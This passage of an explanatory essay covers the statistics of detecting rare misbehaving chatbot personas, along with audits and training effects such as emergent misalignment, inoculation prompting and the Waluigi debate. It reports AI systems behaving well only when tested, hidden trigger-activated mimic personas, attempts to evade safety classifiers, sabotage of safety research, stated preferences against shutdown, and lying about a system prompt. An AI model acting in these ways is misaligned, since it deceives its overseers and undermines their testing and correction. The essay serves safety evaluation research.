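The ratio of the two models' probabilities for a transcript makes this exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{transcript} \mid X)}{P(\text{transcript} \mid Y)} = \sum_z P_Y(z \mid \text{transcript})\, \frac{\pi_z^X}{\pi_z^Y}$$

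The equation follows from writing the numerator of the left-hand side as a sum over personas, then multiplying and dividing each term by that persona's starting weight in Y. The right-hand side is an average of the ratios $\pi_z^X/\pi_z^Y$, which are 0.5/0.98 = 0.51 for Steady and 0.5/0.02 = 25 for Erratic. An average can't lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so from even odds, no single transcript of any length can take the probability of X below 0.338 or above 0.962. Each further fresh conversation multiplies the odds by another number between 0.51 and 25, so ten conversations can move the probability past these limits.

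The same limit applies to estimating how often the model is rude overall. Replies from one conversation resemble each other, so they contain less information than the same number of independent replies. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two replies in the same conversation, $k$ replies are worth

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In Model X the correlation is 1/3. Ten replies from one conversation are worth 2.5 independent replies, a hundred are worth 2.9, and even an endless conversation is worth only 3.

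This argument depends on each persona behaving the same way under every candidate model. If the candidates differ in how often Erratic is rude, a long conversation with Erratic can show which rate is correct.

### What one-reply samples miss

Suppose a third model has only one persona, which is rude in 25% of its replies, independently of anything it has already written. Its first reply is rude a quarter of the time, just as with Model X, so an observer could not tell the two models apart even from a million one-reply conversations. Yet half of X's users will never see a rude reply, while the third model is occasionally rude to everyone who talks to it for long enough.

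A second reply is enough to separate them:

| Two-reply conversation | Model X | One persona, rude in 25% of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Both replies polite | 0.625 | 0.5625 |
| One polite, one rude | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Both replies rude | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

Two rude replies in a row are twice as common in X, because the first one shows that Erratic is writing, but the difference is still fairly small. If X is running, evidence that grows at the average rate reaches odds of 100 to 1 after about 90 two-reply conversations, or about four ten-reply conversations.

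Falck and colleagues make the same point about language models in general. They note that when each item is 0 or 1, samples of whole sequences can reveal the distribution of the hidden rate, but samples of the next item alone can't.

### De Finetti's theorem

A sequence is exchangeable if reordering its items never changes its probability. Model X's replies are exchangeable, since "polite, polite, rude" has the same probability as "rude, polite, polite". De Finetti's theorem says that every endless exchangeable sequence of polite and rude replies is equivalent to a mixture of sources with fixed rates of rudeness. It also says that only one such mixture fits. Let $\theta$ be the rate of rudeness in a conversation and $\mu$ the distribution of $\theta$ over all conversations. Any particular sequence of $n$ replies, $r$ of them rude, then has probability

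$$\int_0^1 \theta^r (1-\theta)^{n-r}\, d\mu(\theta)$$

For Model X, $\mu$ puts half its weight on $\theta = 0$ and half on $\theta = 0.5$. For the model with one persona, $\mu$ puts all its weight on $\theta = 0.25$.

The theorem lets a tester talk about a distribution of rates without first deciding what a persona is. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *De Finetti theorem* points out, however, that it fails for finite sequences. A chatbot that always gives two replies, one polite and one rude, with both orders equally likely, is a counterexample. Its replies are exchangeable, but no mixture of fixed rates produces them. A mixture that never gave two rude replies could contain only personas that are never rude, so it could not produce the one rude reply this chatbot always gives.

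The failure matters less when the replies are the start of a much longer exchangeable sequence. According to *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), some mixture gives every event in the first $k$ items of a sequence of $n$ a probability within $2ck/n$ of the true one, where $c$ is the number of possible values for each item. For the first ten of 1,000 polite-or-rude replies, this bound is 0.04.

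Exchangeability is the more doubtful assumption for a chatbot. A persona doesn't show a behavior at a fixed rate if it becomes irritable as the conversation goes on, or if the questions become more provocative. A tester can keep the questions from escalating by asking similar ones in random order, but this doesn't keep the persona from becoming irritable.

### How many replies identify a mixture

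Statisticians call a mixture identifiable if no other mixture of the permitted kind gives the data the same distribution. Blischke (1962), in *Moment Estimators for the Parameters of a Mixture of Two Binomial Distributions*, notes that nobody can estimate a mixture's parameters unless the mixture is identifiable. If every conversation has the same number of replies, the number of rude replies per conversation follows a mixture of binomial distributions. Teicher (1963), in *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures*, observes that such mixtures are not identifiable in general.

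Two replies per conversation are too few to identify even two personas. Model X gives two rude replies with probability 0.125, one with probability 0.25 and none with probability 0.625. So does a mixture of an always-rude persona with weight 0.1 and a persona with weight 0.9 that is rude in one reply out of six. Even with unlimited two-reply conversations, a tester therefore could not tell whether the model contains a reliably polite persona or an always-rude one. A third reply distinguishes the two mixtures, because three rude replies in a row have probability 0.0625 in X and 0.104 in the other. Again going by the average rate, a tester would need about 38 three-reply conversations from X to reach odds of 100 to 1 in its favor.

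The general condition is that a mixture of $m$ personas requires at least

$$n \ge 2m - 1$$

replies per conversation. One part of this follows from counting. A mixture of $m$ personas has $m$ rates of rudeness and $m-1$ free weights, which makes $2m-1$ unknowns, while conversations of $n$ replies supply only $n$ independent frequencies.

Conversations of $2m-1$ replies are enough to identify a mixture of $m$ personas. The probability of $j$ rude replies in a row is the average of $\theta^j$, so these conversations determine the average of every polynomial in $\theta$ of degree at most $2m-1$. Two mixtures of $m$ personas contain at most $2m$ different rates between them, so for each rate there is a polynomial of degree at most $2m-1$ that equals 1 at that rate and 0 at the others. The average of this polynomial is the weight of that rate. If the two mixtures give these conversations the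 same probabilities, they must therefore give every rate the same weight.

Later papers credit this condition to different people. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (2022) cites Teicher's 1963 paper, *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) cites Teicher's 1961 paper, and Vandermeulen and Scott's *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) cites a 1964 paper by Blischke. Vandermeulen and Scott prove that the same number is enough for any kind of observation, so it applies to whole replies as well as to the labels "polite" and "rude".

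A year later, Vandermeulen and Scott (2016), in *An Operator Theoretic Approach to Nonparametric Mixture Models*, showed that excluding every other mixture, including those with more personas, takes $2m$ observations, one more than before. A tester who doesn't know the number of personas should therefore plan for four replies per conversation to confirm a mixture of two. Model X needs only three, because three-reply conversations determine the average of $\theta(\theta - 0.5)^2$, which is zero for X. This expression is never negative, so any mixture that matches X must put all its weight on rates of 0 and 0.5.

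More detailed labels can reduce the number of replies needed. Suppose the tester records the tone, subject and length of each reply, and no persona's distribution over these labels is a weighted sum of the others', even with negative weights. Vandermeulen and Scott show that three replies are then enough to identify the mixture, however many personas it contains. If each persona sometimes writes a kind of reply that none of the others ever writes, two replies are enough. Steady does not meet this last condition because Erratic also writes polite replies.

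These results assume unlimited conversations and fixed habits. With a limited sample, personas that behave almost alike are very hard to tell apart, even when the condition holds.

### Three hundred replies without any rudeness

Often a tester sees nothing bad at all and wants to know how common a bad persona could still be. Suppose the budget is 300 replies and every one is polite. Let $N$ be the number of conversations, $w$ the starting weight of Erratic and $d_k$ the chance that Erratic is rude at least once in $k$ replies, which is $1 - 2^{-k}$. The probability of seeing no rudeness is $(1 - w d_k)^N$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $w$ at which this probability falls to 5%. Since $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05, it is approximately

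$$w \approx \frac{3}{N d_k}$$

With 300 conversations of one reply, the bound is 3/(300 × 0.5), or 2%. With 150 conversations of two replies it is 2.7%, and with 60 of five it is 5.2%. Extra replies in the same conversation give further chances to detect Erratic, but half of its conversations are already rude at the first reply. A new conversation is another draw from the starting weights.

The bound means that a model with a weight above 2% would usually have failed the test. Model Y, whose weight is exactly 2%, would produce 300 polite openings about one time in twenty. The bound doesn't mean that the weight has a 95% chance of being below 2%, because that chance also depends on what the observer believed beforehand.

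Fresh conversations from the same prompt are independent draws whether or not the model updates like a mixture of personas. If 300 of them all open politely, an observer can therefore estimate, for any model, that at most about 1% of openings are rude. The 2% limit on the bad persona's share depends on the theory of personas, and it assumes that the bad persona is rude in half of its first replies.

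This assumption matters a lot. If the bad persona is rude in only one reply out of a hundred, 300 polite replies give the tester almost no information about its weight, however they are divided into conversations. Even a model that always used the bad persona would give 300 polite replies about 5% of the time. To lower the upper bound on the weight to 2%, the tester would need about 15,000 conversations of one reply each, or about 240 conversations of a hundred replies each.

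### Personas that appear only late

Now suppose the bad persona is polite for its first nine replies and rude from the tenth onwards. Conversations of fewer than ten replies never reveal it, so the bound depends on how many conversations reach the tenth reply:

| Arrangement of 300 polite replies | Upper bound for Erratic | Upper bound for the late persona |
|---|---|---|
| 300 conversations of 1 reply | 2% | none |
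| 150 conversations of 2 replies | 2.7% | none |
| 60 conversations of 5 replies | 5.2% | none |
| 30 conversations of 10 replies | 10% | 10% |
| 15 conversations of 20 replies | 20% | 20% |

The best design for Erratic is useless for the late persona. After 300 polite openings, its weight could be anything up to 100%.

For the same number of replies, an observer finds more rudeness in short conversations if the risk of a first rude reply falls during a conversation, as it does with Erratic in the mixture. If the risk rises, the observer finds more in long conversations. If it stays low and level, as with a character who has a 1% chance of turning bad at each reply, the choice makes little difference as long as the conversations are much shorter than a hundred replies.

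A tester who doesn't know which pattern to expect can split the budget between short and long conversations. With 150 conversations of one reply and 15 of ten, the bound is 3.3% for Erratic and 20% for the late persona. Compared with using only one-reply conversations, this loosens the bound for Erratic slightly and gives some information about the late persona, where there would otherwise be none. The long conversations also supply 15 more first replies, so the tester should record the reply number of every failure, not just whether a conversation failed.

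No finite design covers every possible delay. If the persona first appears in the fortieth reply, even the twenty-reply conversations won't show it. The length of the longest test should therefore depend on how long people's real conversations last.

### Resampling from the middle of a conversation

A tester can also measure the persona weights partway through a conversation by copying it up to that point and generating many new replies. After three polite replies from Model X, about 56 of 1,000 new replies would be rude, compared with about 250 of 1,000 opening replies in fresh conversations.

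The copies all share the same beginning, which can be misleading. In 56% of conversations with Model X, the first three replies are all polite, and 1 in 18 of the resampled fourth replies is rude. In the other 44%, Erratic has already been rude, and half of the resampled replies are rude. A tester who resampled from one conversation would therefore estimate a rate of about 6% or 50%, and extra copies would only narrow the estimate around the wrong rate. Averaging over many conversations gives the correct rate of 25%.

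In theory, a tester can overcome the limit on what one conversation reveals about the starting weights by copying the conversation and resampling the next reply many times. The tester can estimate the current weights from the share of rude replies, then work back to the starting weights. If 1 in 18 resampled replies is rude, the current odds on Erratic against Steady are 1 to 8. The three polite replies reduced those odds by a factor of eight, so they started at 1 to 1.

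This calculation requires knowing exactly how both personas behave, and it quickly becomes impractical. After ten polite replies, Model X has only a 1 in 2,050 chance of being rude next. The tester would need about 6,100 copies that all reply politely before the chance of X producing that result fell below 5%. Eleven fresh conversations would reach the same threshold. Copies made after a rude reply can't distinguish X from Y, for the same reason that inserting a rude reply couldn't.

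Resampling is more useful when the question is about a particular situation. A developer who finds a real conversation in which the model nearly deleted a customer's files may want to know how likely the deletion was. The developer can estimate this by rerunning the conversation a thousand times from just before that moment. The same number of fresh conversations might never reach a similar moment.

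### Personas that no test distinguishes

More conversations don't help if two personas behave alike on every input in the test. If $z$ and $z'$ give every observed reply the same probability, the likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(z \mid \text{data})}{P(z' \mid \text{data})} = \frac{\pi_z}{\pi_{z'}}$$

Suppose Model X's weight of 0.5 on Steady is split into 0.3 on Steady and 0.2 on a mimic like those in Nardo's revised example. The mimic behaves like Steady unless a five-word trigger phrase appears. The model with the mimic gives every transcript without that phrase the same probability as X does, so the tester can use such transcripts to measure the combined weight of 0.5 but not how it divides. The tester would have to judge the split from other information, such as how the developer trained the model.

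Trying phrases at random would take too long. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word phrases, and a tester who tried a billion every second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. Testing likely phrases is more sensible, but its success depends on guessing well what would trigger the mimic.

If two personas behave alike on every possible input, tested or not, the difference between them has no practical consequences for users. A difference that appears only outside testing is harder to deal with. For example, a persona might behave well only when a conversation looks like a test. The tester would then need more realistic tests or some way to examine or alter the network.

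Anthropic tried the second approach on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's report that suppressing the network's internal representations of being tested led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers. This is evidence of a difference that ordinary sampling in the same tests would have missed. But people don't use the altered network, so the size of the increase doesn't directly measure how the original behaves outside testing.

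### An audit of Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an audit that combines several of these designs. In each investigation, another AI model plays the user, writes the developer's instructions and can simulate the results of tools. A third model then scores Opus 5's behaviour. Anthropic ran about 3,200 investigations, two for each of about 1,600 scenario descriptions.

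Suppose some behaviour appeared in none of the 3,200 investigations. If the investigations were independent, the 95% upper bound on its frequency would be 3/3,200, or about 0.09%. If the scenario alone determined whether the behaviour appeared, the second run of each scenario would add no information, and the bound would be 3/1,600, or 0.19%. The correct bound lies between these two, and it applies to Anthropic's largely handwritten scenarios rather than to ordinary use. Anthropic rightly says that the scores are valuable mainly for comparing models.

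The audit runs only two investigations per scenario. If a bad persona appeared in half of all investigations of a scenario, there would be a 25% chance that it appeared in neither of the two, and if it appeared in 10%, that chance would be 81%. The audit is therefore much better at finding a persona that appears across many scenarios than one that appears occasionally in a single scenario.

Each investigation can contain dozens of conversations, but they are not independent samples of typical behaviour. The investigating model can restart a conversation, which clears Opus 5's context, but may base its next approach on earlier conversations. This helps to find bad behaviour but distorts any estimate of how often it occurs. The investigating model can also rewind to an earlier point and try a different continuation, as in resampling. In 163 scenarios, Anthropic began from real sessions that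 a screening process had picked as good opportunities to undermine the company or its safety work. These scenarios measure behaviour at moments of unusual temptation, which it makes sense to test more often than they occur.

The same document reports separate tests of harmful requests, in which longer conversations produced many more failures. On suicide and self-harm, without a developer's prompt, Opus 5 gave a harmless response to 99.28% of single requests that might indicate risk, but it responded appropriately throughout only 69% (±9 percentage points) of longer conversations. On child safety, the figures were 100% and 86%.

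These gaps show that testing with single requests is not enough, but they don't show that a bad persona appears late in a conversation. The longer conversations also used simulated users with objectives and tactics written by Anthropic's experts, and graders applied different standards to the two kinds of test. Length alone would be a weak explanation for the suicide and self-harm results. If each reply independently had the 0.72% failure rate of the single requests, a conversation would need about 51 replies before the chance that all of them were appropriate fell to 69%.

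If the margins are ordinary 95% margins for independent samples, they imply about 6,900 responses for the single-request result and about 100 conversations for the longer test. If a persona failed in 2% of conversations, a test of 100 would have about a 13% chance of showing no failures.

The starting prompt also made a large difference. With the instructions Anthropic uses in its own chat product, the share of suicide and self-harm conversations in which the model responded appropriately rose from 69% to 90%. Fresh conversations sample the model's behavior under one particular prompt, so a developer who writes different instructions needs new samples.

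Anthropic also monitored internal use, which is closer to the situation most users care about. It found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At a rate of one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 independent completions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. Completions from the same session are unlikely to be independent, so a tester would probably need more in practice.

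## Separating changes made by training from both kinds of updating

In both kinds of updating described so far, the model's parameters stay fixed while its persona weights, or an observer's opinion of it, change. People also use "updating" to mean training, which changes the parameters, often using text that earlier versions of the model wrote. Training on a rude reply can affect every later conversation, including those that don't have the reply in their context.

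### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the persona selection model in February 2026. It treats post-training as evidence about a character. Training on ordinary text leaves a model with many hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then pairs an input $x$ with a reply $y$. Hypotheses that make this reply likely gain weight, and the others lose it. In the notation used so far,

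$$\pi_z^{\text{new}} \propto \pi_z\, P(y \mid x, z)$$

This has the same form as the rule for persona weights within a conversation, except that it changes the weights each conversation starts with.

Marks and colleagues call the literal version of this idea "fine-tuning = conditioning" and think it somewhat too strong. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small set of examples. One of their experiments shows why they think this. They wrote a user's message in which a coin flip chose between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and a harmful one that it tends to avoid, and let the model write how the coin landed. When heads meant the preferred task, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The base model usually stayed near even odds. Because the model was writing part of the user's turn, a change confined to the Assistant's character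 can't easily explain the result.

Anthropic's summary of *the persona selection model* includes two reservations. Post-training might give a model goals of its own, separate from those of any character. Post-training also grew substantially in 2025, and the account may become less accurate as it grows. One reader of the full post argued that heavy reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others, would gradually distort the Assistant into something unlike any character in the pretraining text. Bayes' rule can't describe that change, because it keeps a persona with a starting weight of zero at zero.

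Training can also change how a persona behaves without changing how often it appears. *R$^2$A* (2026) separates the two by writing a model's output in terms of persona selection and persona realisation. Suppose training raises the rate of rude first replies in Model X, the even mixture of Steady and Erratic, from 0.25 to 0.4. Erratic's starting weight may have risen from 0.5 to 0.8, or its weight may have stayed the same while its rate of rude replies rose to 80%. Two-reply conversations can distinguish these changes, because both replies are rude with probability 0.2 in the first case and 0.32 in the second.

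### One rude reply, three processes

Suppose an observer who is undecided between Models X and Y sees a rude first reply, and X is the model that wrote it. (Y gives Erratic a starting weight of only 0.02.)

| | Conditioning in a conversation | The developer's inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The persona weights in this context | The developer's probabilities for the candidate models | The parameters, and so the starting weights and the personas' habits |
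| Who chooses the evidence | Whoever writes the text in the context | Whoever designs the test and selects the transcripts | The developer, who picks or rewards the outputs |
| Effect on a fresh conversation | None | None, though the developer's forecast changes | Whatever training changed |
| Effect of the rude reply | Erratic's weight rises from 0.5 to 1 | The probability of X rises from 0.5 to 0.96 | Depends on whether the developer rewards, penalises or discards it |

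Training is the only case where the effect of the reply depends on what the developer wants. The same rude reply can make Erratic more common if the developer trains the model to imitate it, or less common if the developer penalises it.

### Training on polite replies only

Language models usually learn by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps that make the training text more probable. To see what one step does to a persona, suppose that a single adjustable number $\theta$, the log odds of Erratic against Steady, sets Erratic's starting weight $w$. If the developer trains on a first reply $u$, the push on $\theta$ is proportional to

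$$\frac{d \log P(u)}{d\theta} = w(u) - w$$

where $w(u)$ is Erratic's weight after the model has read $u$. Training therefore moves the starting weight in the same direction as reading the reply moves the persona weight, but usually much less far. For Model X, a polite reply gives a push of $1/3 - 1/2 = -1/6$ and a rude one a push of $1 - 1/2 = +1/2$. With a step size of 0.1, the polite reply lowers Erratic's starting weight from 0.5 to 0.496 and the rude reply raises it to 0.512.

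If the developer trains on the model's own replies without filtering them, the average push is $0.75 \times (-1/6) + 0.25 \times 1/2 = 0$, by the martingale result. If the developer discards the rude replies, every push is $-1/6$, so the average is also $-1/6$. One condition for a martingale is that replies appear with the model's own probabilities, and filtering deliberately breaks it.

In the earlier count of 1,000 conversations with Model X, Erratic wrote 250 of the 750 that opened politely. Keeping only those 750 lowers Erratic's share of the conversations from 1/2 to 1/3.

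A new model's behavior after training on the 750 conversations depends on what the training can change. If training can change only the starting weights, and sets them to each author's share of the 750 conversations, Erratic starts at 1/3 and the model's first reply is rude one time in six. Repeating the procedure would lower Erratic's weight to 1/5, then 1/9. If the new model instead matches the 750 conversations exactly, including the later replies, it always opens politely, but its second reply is rude one time in six because Erratic can still be rude after the first reply. A filter that checked the first ten replies would lower Erratic's share to 1/1025 and delay any rudeness until at least the eleventh. A developer should therefore test a filtered model with conversations longer than the ones the filter examined.

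### Training on everything the model writes

The zero average push doesn't require personas or a mixture. For any network whose parameters we change by small amounts,

$$\sum_u P(u)\, \nabla \log P(u) = \sum_u \nabla P(u) = \nabla \sum_u P(u) = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the rates of change with respect to all the parameters. So if a developer draws replies from a model's unaltered probabilities and trains on all of them, the expected change at the first step is zero. Sampling at a lower temperature acts as a filter, and at temperature 0.5 the average push on Erratic in Model X is $-0.1$.

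A finite batch of replies usually differs from the average. Suppose a developer samples 100 conversations, each long enough to show which persona wrote it, trains a new model whose starting weights equal the shares in the sample, and repeats this with each new model. Erratic's starting weight is now a martingale from one round to the next. But if a sample contains no conversations by Erratic, Erratic's weight becomes zero and stays zero in every later round. For Model Y, the chance of this in the first round is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%.

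Eventually only one persona is left, and the chance that it is Erratic equals Erratic's original weight, 0.5 for Model X and 0.02 for Model Y. A single long conversation also settles on one persona, but starting a new conversation makes the other persona possible again, whereas training removes it for every user. The process is slow if both personas are common. With 100 conversations per round, the average of $w(1-w)$, the earlier measure of uncertainty, falls by 1% each round, so halving it would take about 69 rounds for Model X.

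Researchers call the general problem model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) reports that rare kinds of text disappear when each generation of a model trains on the output of the last. Keeping the original data largely prevents this. If the developer starts with 100 real conversations, half by each persona, and adds 100 generated ones each round without discarding any, Erratic's share moves less and less, and its standard deviation never exceeds about 0.04. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) reports a similar benefit for language models.

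### Insecure code and broad misalignment

The best-known evidence for the persona selection model comes from training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

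The frequency of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. According to Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a rate of about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later model. In this kind of test, another model, the judge, scores each answer for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and an answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that a different judge or threshold can also substantially change the rate for the same answers.

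Other training data have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and each version became broadly misaligned. Rewarding wrong answers had the same result in o3-mini, a reasoning model. Because a reward contains far less information than a written example, they suggest that training draws on something already in the model. Inside GPT-4o they found a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity present in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

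According to the persona selection model, people who slip security holes into other people's code are more likely than most to be malicious, so training on such code gives more weight to malicious versions of the Assistant. A critic of the full post objected that this explanation came after the fact. The critic argued that the same theory could have explained the model staying harmless, since most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know better. A defender of the post replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary mistakes. About a sixth of them add an unrequested command that gives every user of a computer full access to a file.

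The critic is right that successful predictions made in advance would be better evidence. But the argument from base rates is weaker than it looks, because it considers only one example. Suppose careless authors outnumber malicious ones 99 to 1, and a careless author leaves a security hole in 20% of answers and a malicious one in 90%. One insecure answer raises the probability of malice from 1% to only about 4%. Four insecure answers from the same author raise it to 81%, and 6,000 would make it practically certain. Base rates would still determine the conclusion only if some careless persona wrote insecure code as reliably as a malicious one.

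That near-certainty is a problem for the literal version of the theory, because a rate of 6% would be surprisingly low if training had put almost all the weight on a malicious Assistant. Either this malicious character behaves well on most other subjects, or fine-tuning shifts the weight much less than Bayes' rule would.

Nadaf compares the persona explanation with a rival that involves no inference about the author, in which changes that help with the narrow task may disturb other behaviour that depends on the same parts of the network. He told a 14-billion-parameter model that a speaker was either reckless or careful, had it read the same replies in both cases, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences in four unrelated subjects overlapped far more than chance would predict. Removing the shared pattern throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers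 from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the shared pattern to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

These results support the view that fine-tuning uses a pre-existing persona-like structure. However, removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the pattern isn't specific to broad misalignment. All the measurements come from one model, in which training on the security-course version produced 4.5 to 8.0% misaligned answers, against 1.8 to 5.2% for plain insecure code. The contrast that Betley and colleagues reported was therefore absent or reversed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the cause of the broad effect as still contested.

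### What a rate of 20% leaves open

If each misaligned answer comes from a fresh conversation with one question, a rate of 20% is good evidence about how often such conversations go wrong on those questions. Like any test with one reply per conversation, it can't show whether a misaligned answer will be followed by another, and at least three mixtures fit the rate equally well:

| What the fine-tuned model might contain | First answer misaligned | First two answers both misaligned |
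|---|---|---|
| One persona, misaligned in 20% of its answers | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| A persona with weight 0.2 that is always misaligned, and a harmless one | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A persona with weight 0.4 that is misaligned half of the time, and a harmless one | 0.20 | 0.10 |

In the middle row, 80% of conversations would never produce a misaligned answer, however long they ran.

The average can also hide large differences between questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven. A rate of 20% could mean that a model always answers the same fifth of the questions badly and the rest well. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested for this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* by asking each of 350 questions ten times. For all six of their fine-tuned models, a larger share of questions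 got a harmful answer in the worst of ten runs than in a single run, so some questions must get harmful answers on some runs and harmless ones on others.

For the model trained on insecure code, the worst of ten answers was harmful on 65% of questions. We would expect that figure if every answer had a 10% chance of being harmful, but many uneven patterns across questions would also produce it. Because the ten runs were independent, they can't show whether harmful behavior persists within a conversation.

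Weckauff and colleagues also asked the models whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI fit them better. Those trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96 to 100% of runs. Those trained on insecure code, or on bad legal or security advice, chose the aligned description every time, although they also gave many harmful answers. When the insecure-code model had to pick its own answer from a pair, it was right 97% of the time if its answer was harmless but only 14% of the time if its answer was harmful.

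This fits poorly with the idea that every such dataset selects one malicious character, although a malicious character might also lie about itself. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some datasets strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without much changing how the model describes itself. Alternatively, questions about the assistant's nature might bring out a different persona from questions about, say, money. In either case, a developer can't rely on the model's description of itself.

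### Changing what a reply implies

If a training example matters for what it implies about the author, a developer can change its effect by changing the request. Inoculation prompting does this by explicitly asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt and leaving the reply as it is. Suppose a malicious version of the Assistant has a starting weight of 0.02:

| Training prompt | Insecure code from the helpful version | Insecure code from the malicious version | Weight of the malicious version after one example |
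|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary programming request | 1% | 50% | 0.51 |
| A request for insecure code | 90% | 90% | 0.02 |

When the prompt asks for insecure code, both a helpful assistant and a malicious one would write it, so the reply is not evidence of malice. Anthropic reports that training Claude to cheat on programming tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, and that explicitly asking it to cheat during training prevented this. Anthropic compares this to the difference between learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

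Inoculation prompting may leave the bad behaviour in place for prompts like those used in training. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which general tests failed to detect emergent misalignment after inoculation prompting, but the misalignment still appeared on prompts that resembled the training context. The same happened when they diluted the bad examples with harmless data or trained the model on harmless data afterwards.

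Starting weights depend on the opening prompt, so tests that begin fresh conversations with an ordinary prompt could miss this. The result is also a reason for caution about an encouraging finding by Wang and colleagues that 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. A developer who uses either method should also test the model on prompts that resemble the original training data.

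### Whether training favours deceptive characters

Nardo's argument in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* covers training as well as long conversations. Nardo argued that a deceptive character would behave well while people rated its replies, so the ratings wouldn't remove it. Nardo concluded that training on human ratings "selects for the waluigi along with the luigi" and might make chatbots worse.

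The commenter cfoster0 replied that for training to make the problem worse, something would have to favour the deceptive character in particular, and earning good ratings isn't enough. If a deceptive character and a sincere one behave identically throughout training, they receive the same feedback, so nothing strengthens one relative to the other.

Another commenter's example shows how far the two positions agree. Suppose a model starts as an equal mixture of Luigi, who is sincere, Bowser, who is openly villainous, and Waluigi, who is villainous but pretends to be good. Training eliminates Bowser, and the weights of Luigi and Waluigi each rise from 1/3 to 1/2. Nardo is right that Waluigi becomes more common, and cfoster0 is right that he doesn't become more common relative to Luigi. The total weight of the villains falls from 2/3 to 1/2, but the remaining villain is harder to detect because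 the tests that exposed Bowser won't expose him.

Gradient descent need not preserve the ratio between them exactly. If each persona has its own adjustable log weight, the average push on persona $z$ is

$$\pi_z\,(\bar R_z - \bar R)$$

where $\bar R_z$ is the persona's average reward and $\bar R$ the average over the whole mixture. Suppose a sincere persona has a weight of 0.48 and its mimic 0.02. They earn the same reward, but the push on the sincere persona is 24 times as large, so the mimic loses ground. A real network has no such list of adjustable weights, so this shows only that identical behaviour doesn't guarantee identical treatment.

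Nardo offered two reasons to expect a relative gain for deception. The first was a thought experiment in which a thousand characters see training kill off those who misbehave, and become deceptive to survive. But a training step changes a network's parameters, and there is no reason to think the characters the network could express watch this happen. The second was a set of experiments by Perez and colleagues, in which models with more of this training more often expressed a preference not to be shut down, among other worrying traits. This result is a real concern, but it is poor evidence for deceptive characters, because a model that openly states such a preference isn't hiding it.

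Another commenter proposed a mechanism that doesn't require a deceptive character at the start. Part of a network might produce good behaviour when some internal quantity is positive, as it always is during training, and bad behaviour when it is negative. Training would strengthen this part without ever testing the negative case. The commenter had found units in a small language model that normally take only slightly negative values but become positive in response to an unusual prompt. In a separate test, an agent trained to balance a pole became incompetent when one of its inputs moved far outside the training range. Another participant pointed out that becoming incompetent is different from competently pursuing the opposite goal. The tests therefore show only that unfamiliar inputs can disrupt a network.

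The reply by cfoster0 also depends on the two characters behaving identically, but raters can unintentionally favor a deceptive character. Suppose they approve 90% of a flatterer's replies but only 80% of those from a sincere character, who sometimes tells them things they don't want to hear. If the developer keeps only approved replies, each round multiplies the odds on the flatterer by 9/8, so after ten rounds they are more than three times as high.

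Marks and colleagues give an example of a dishonest training target. A developer who wants an assistant to keep its opening instructions secret could train it to reply falsely, "I do not have a system prompt", or to reply that it can't disclose the instructions. Both replies keep the secret, but an honest character would rarely give the false one. According to the persona selection model, training on the false reply would therefore raise the weight of characters who lie. Marks and colleagues recommend the truthful refusal.
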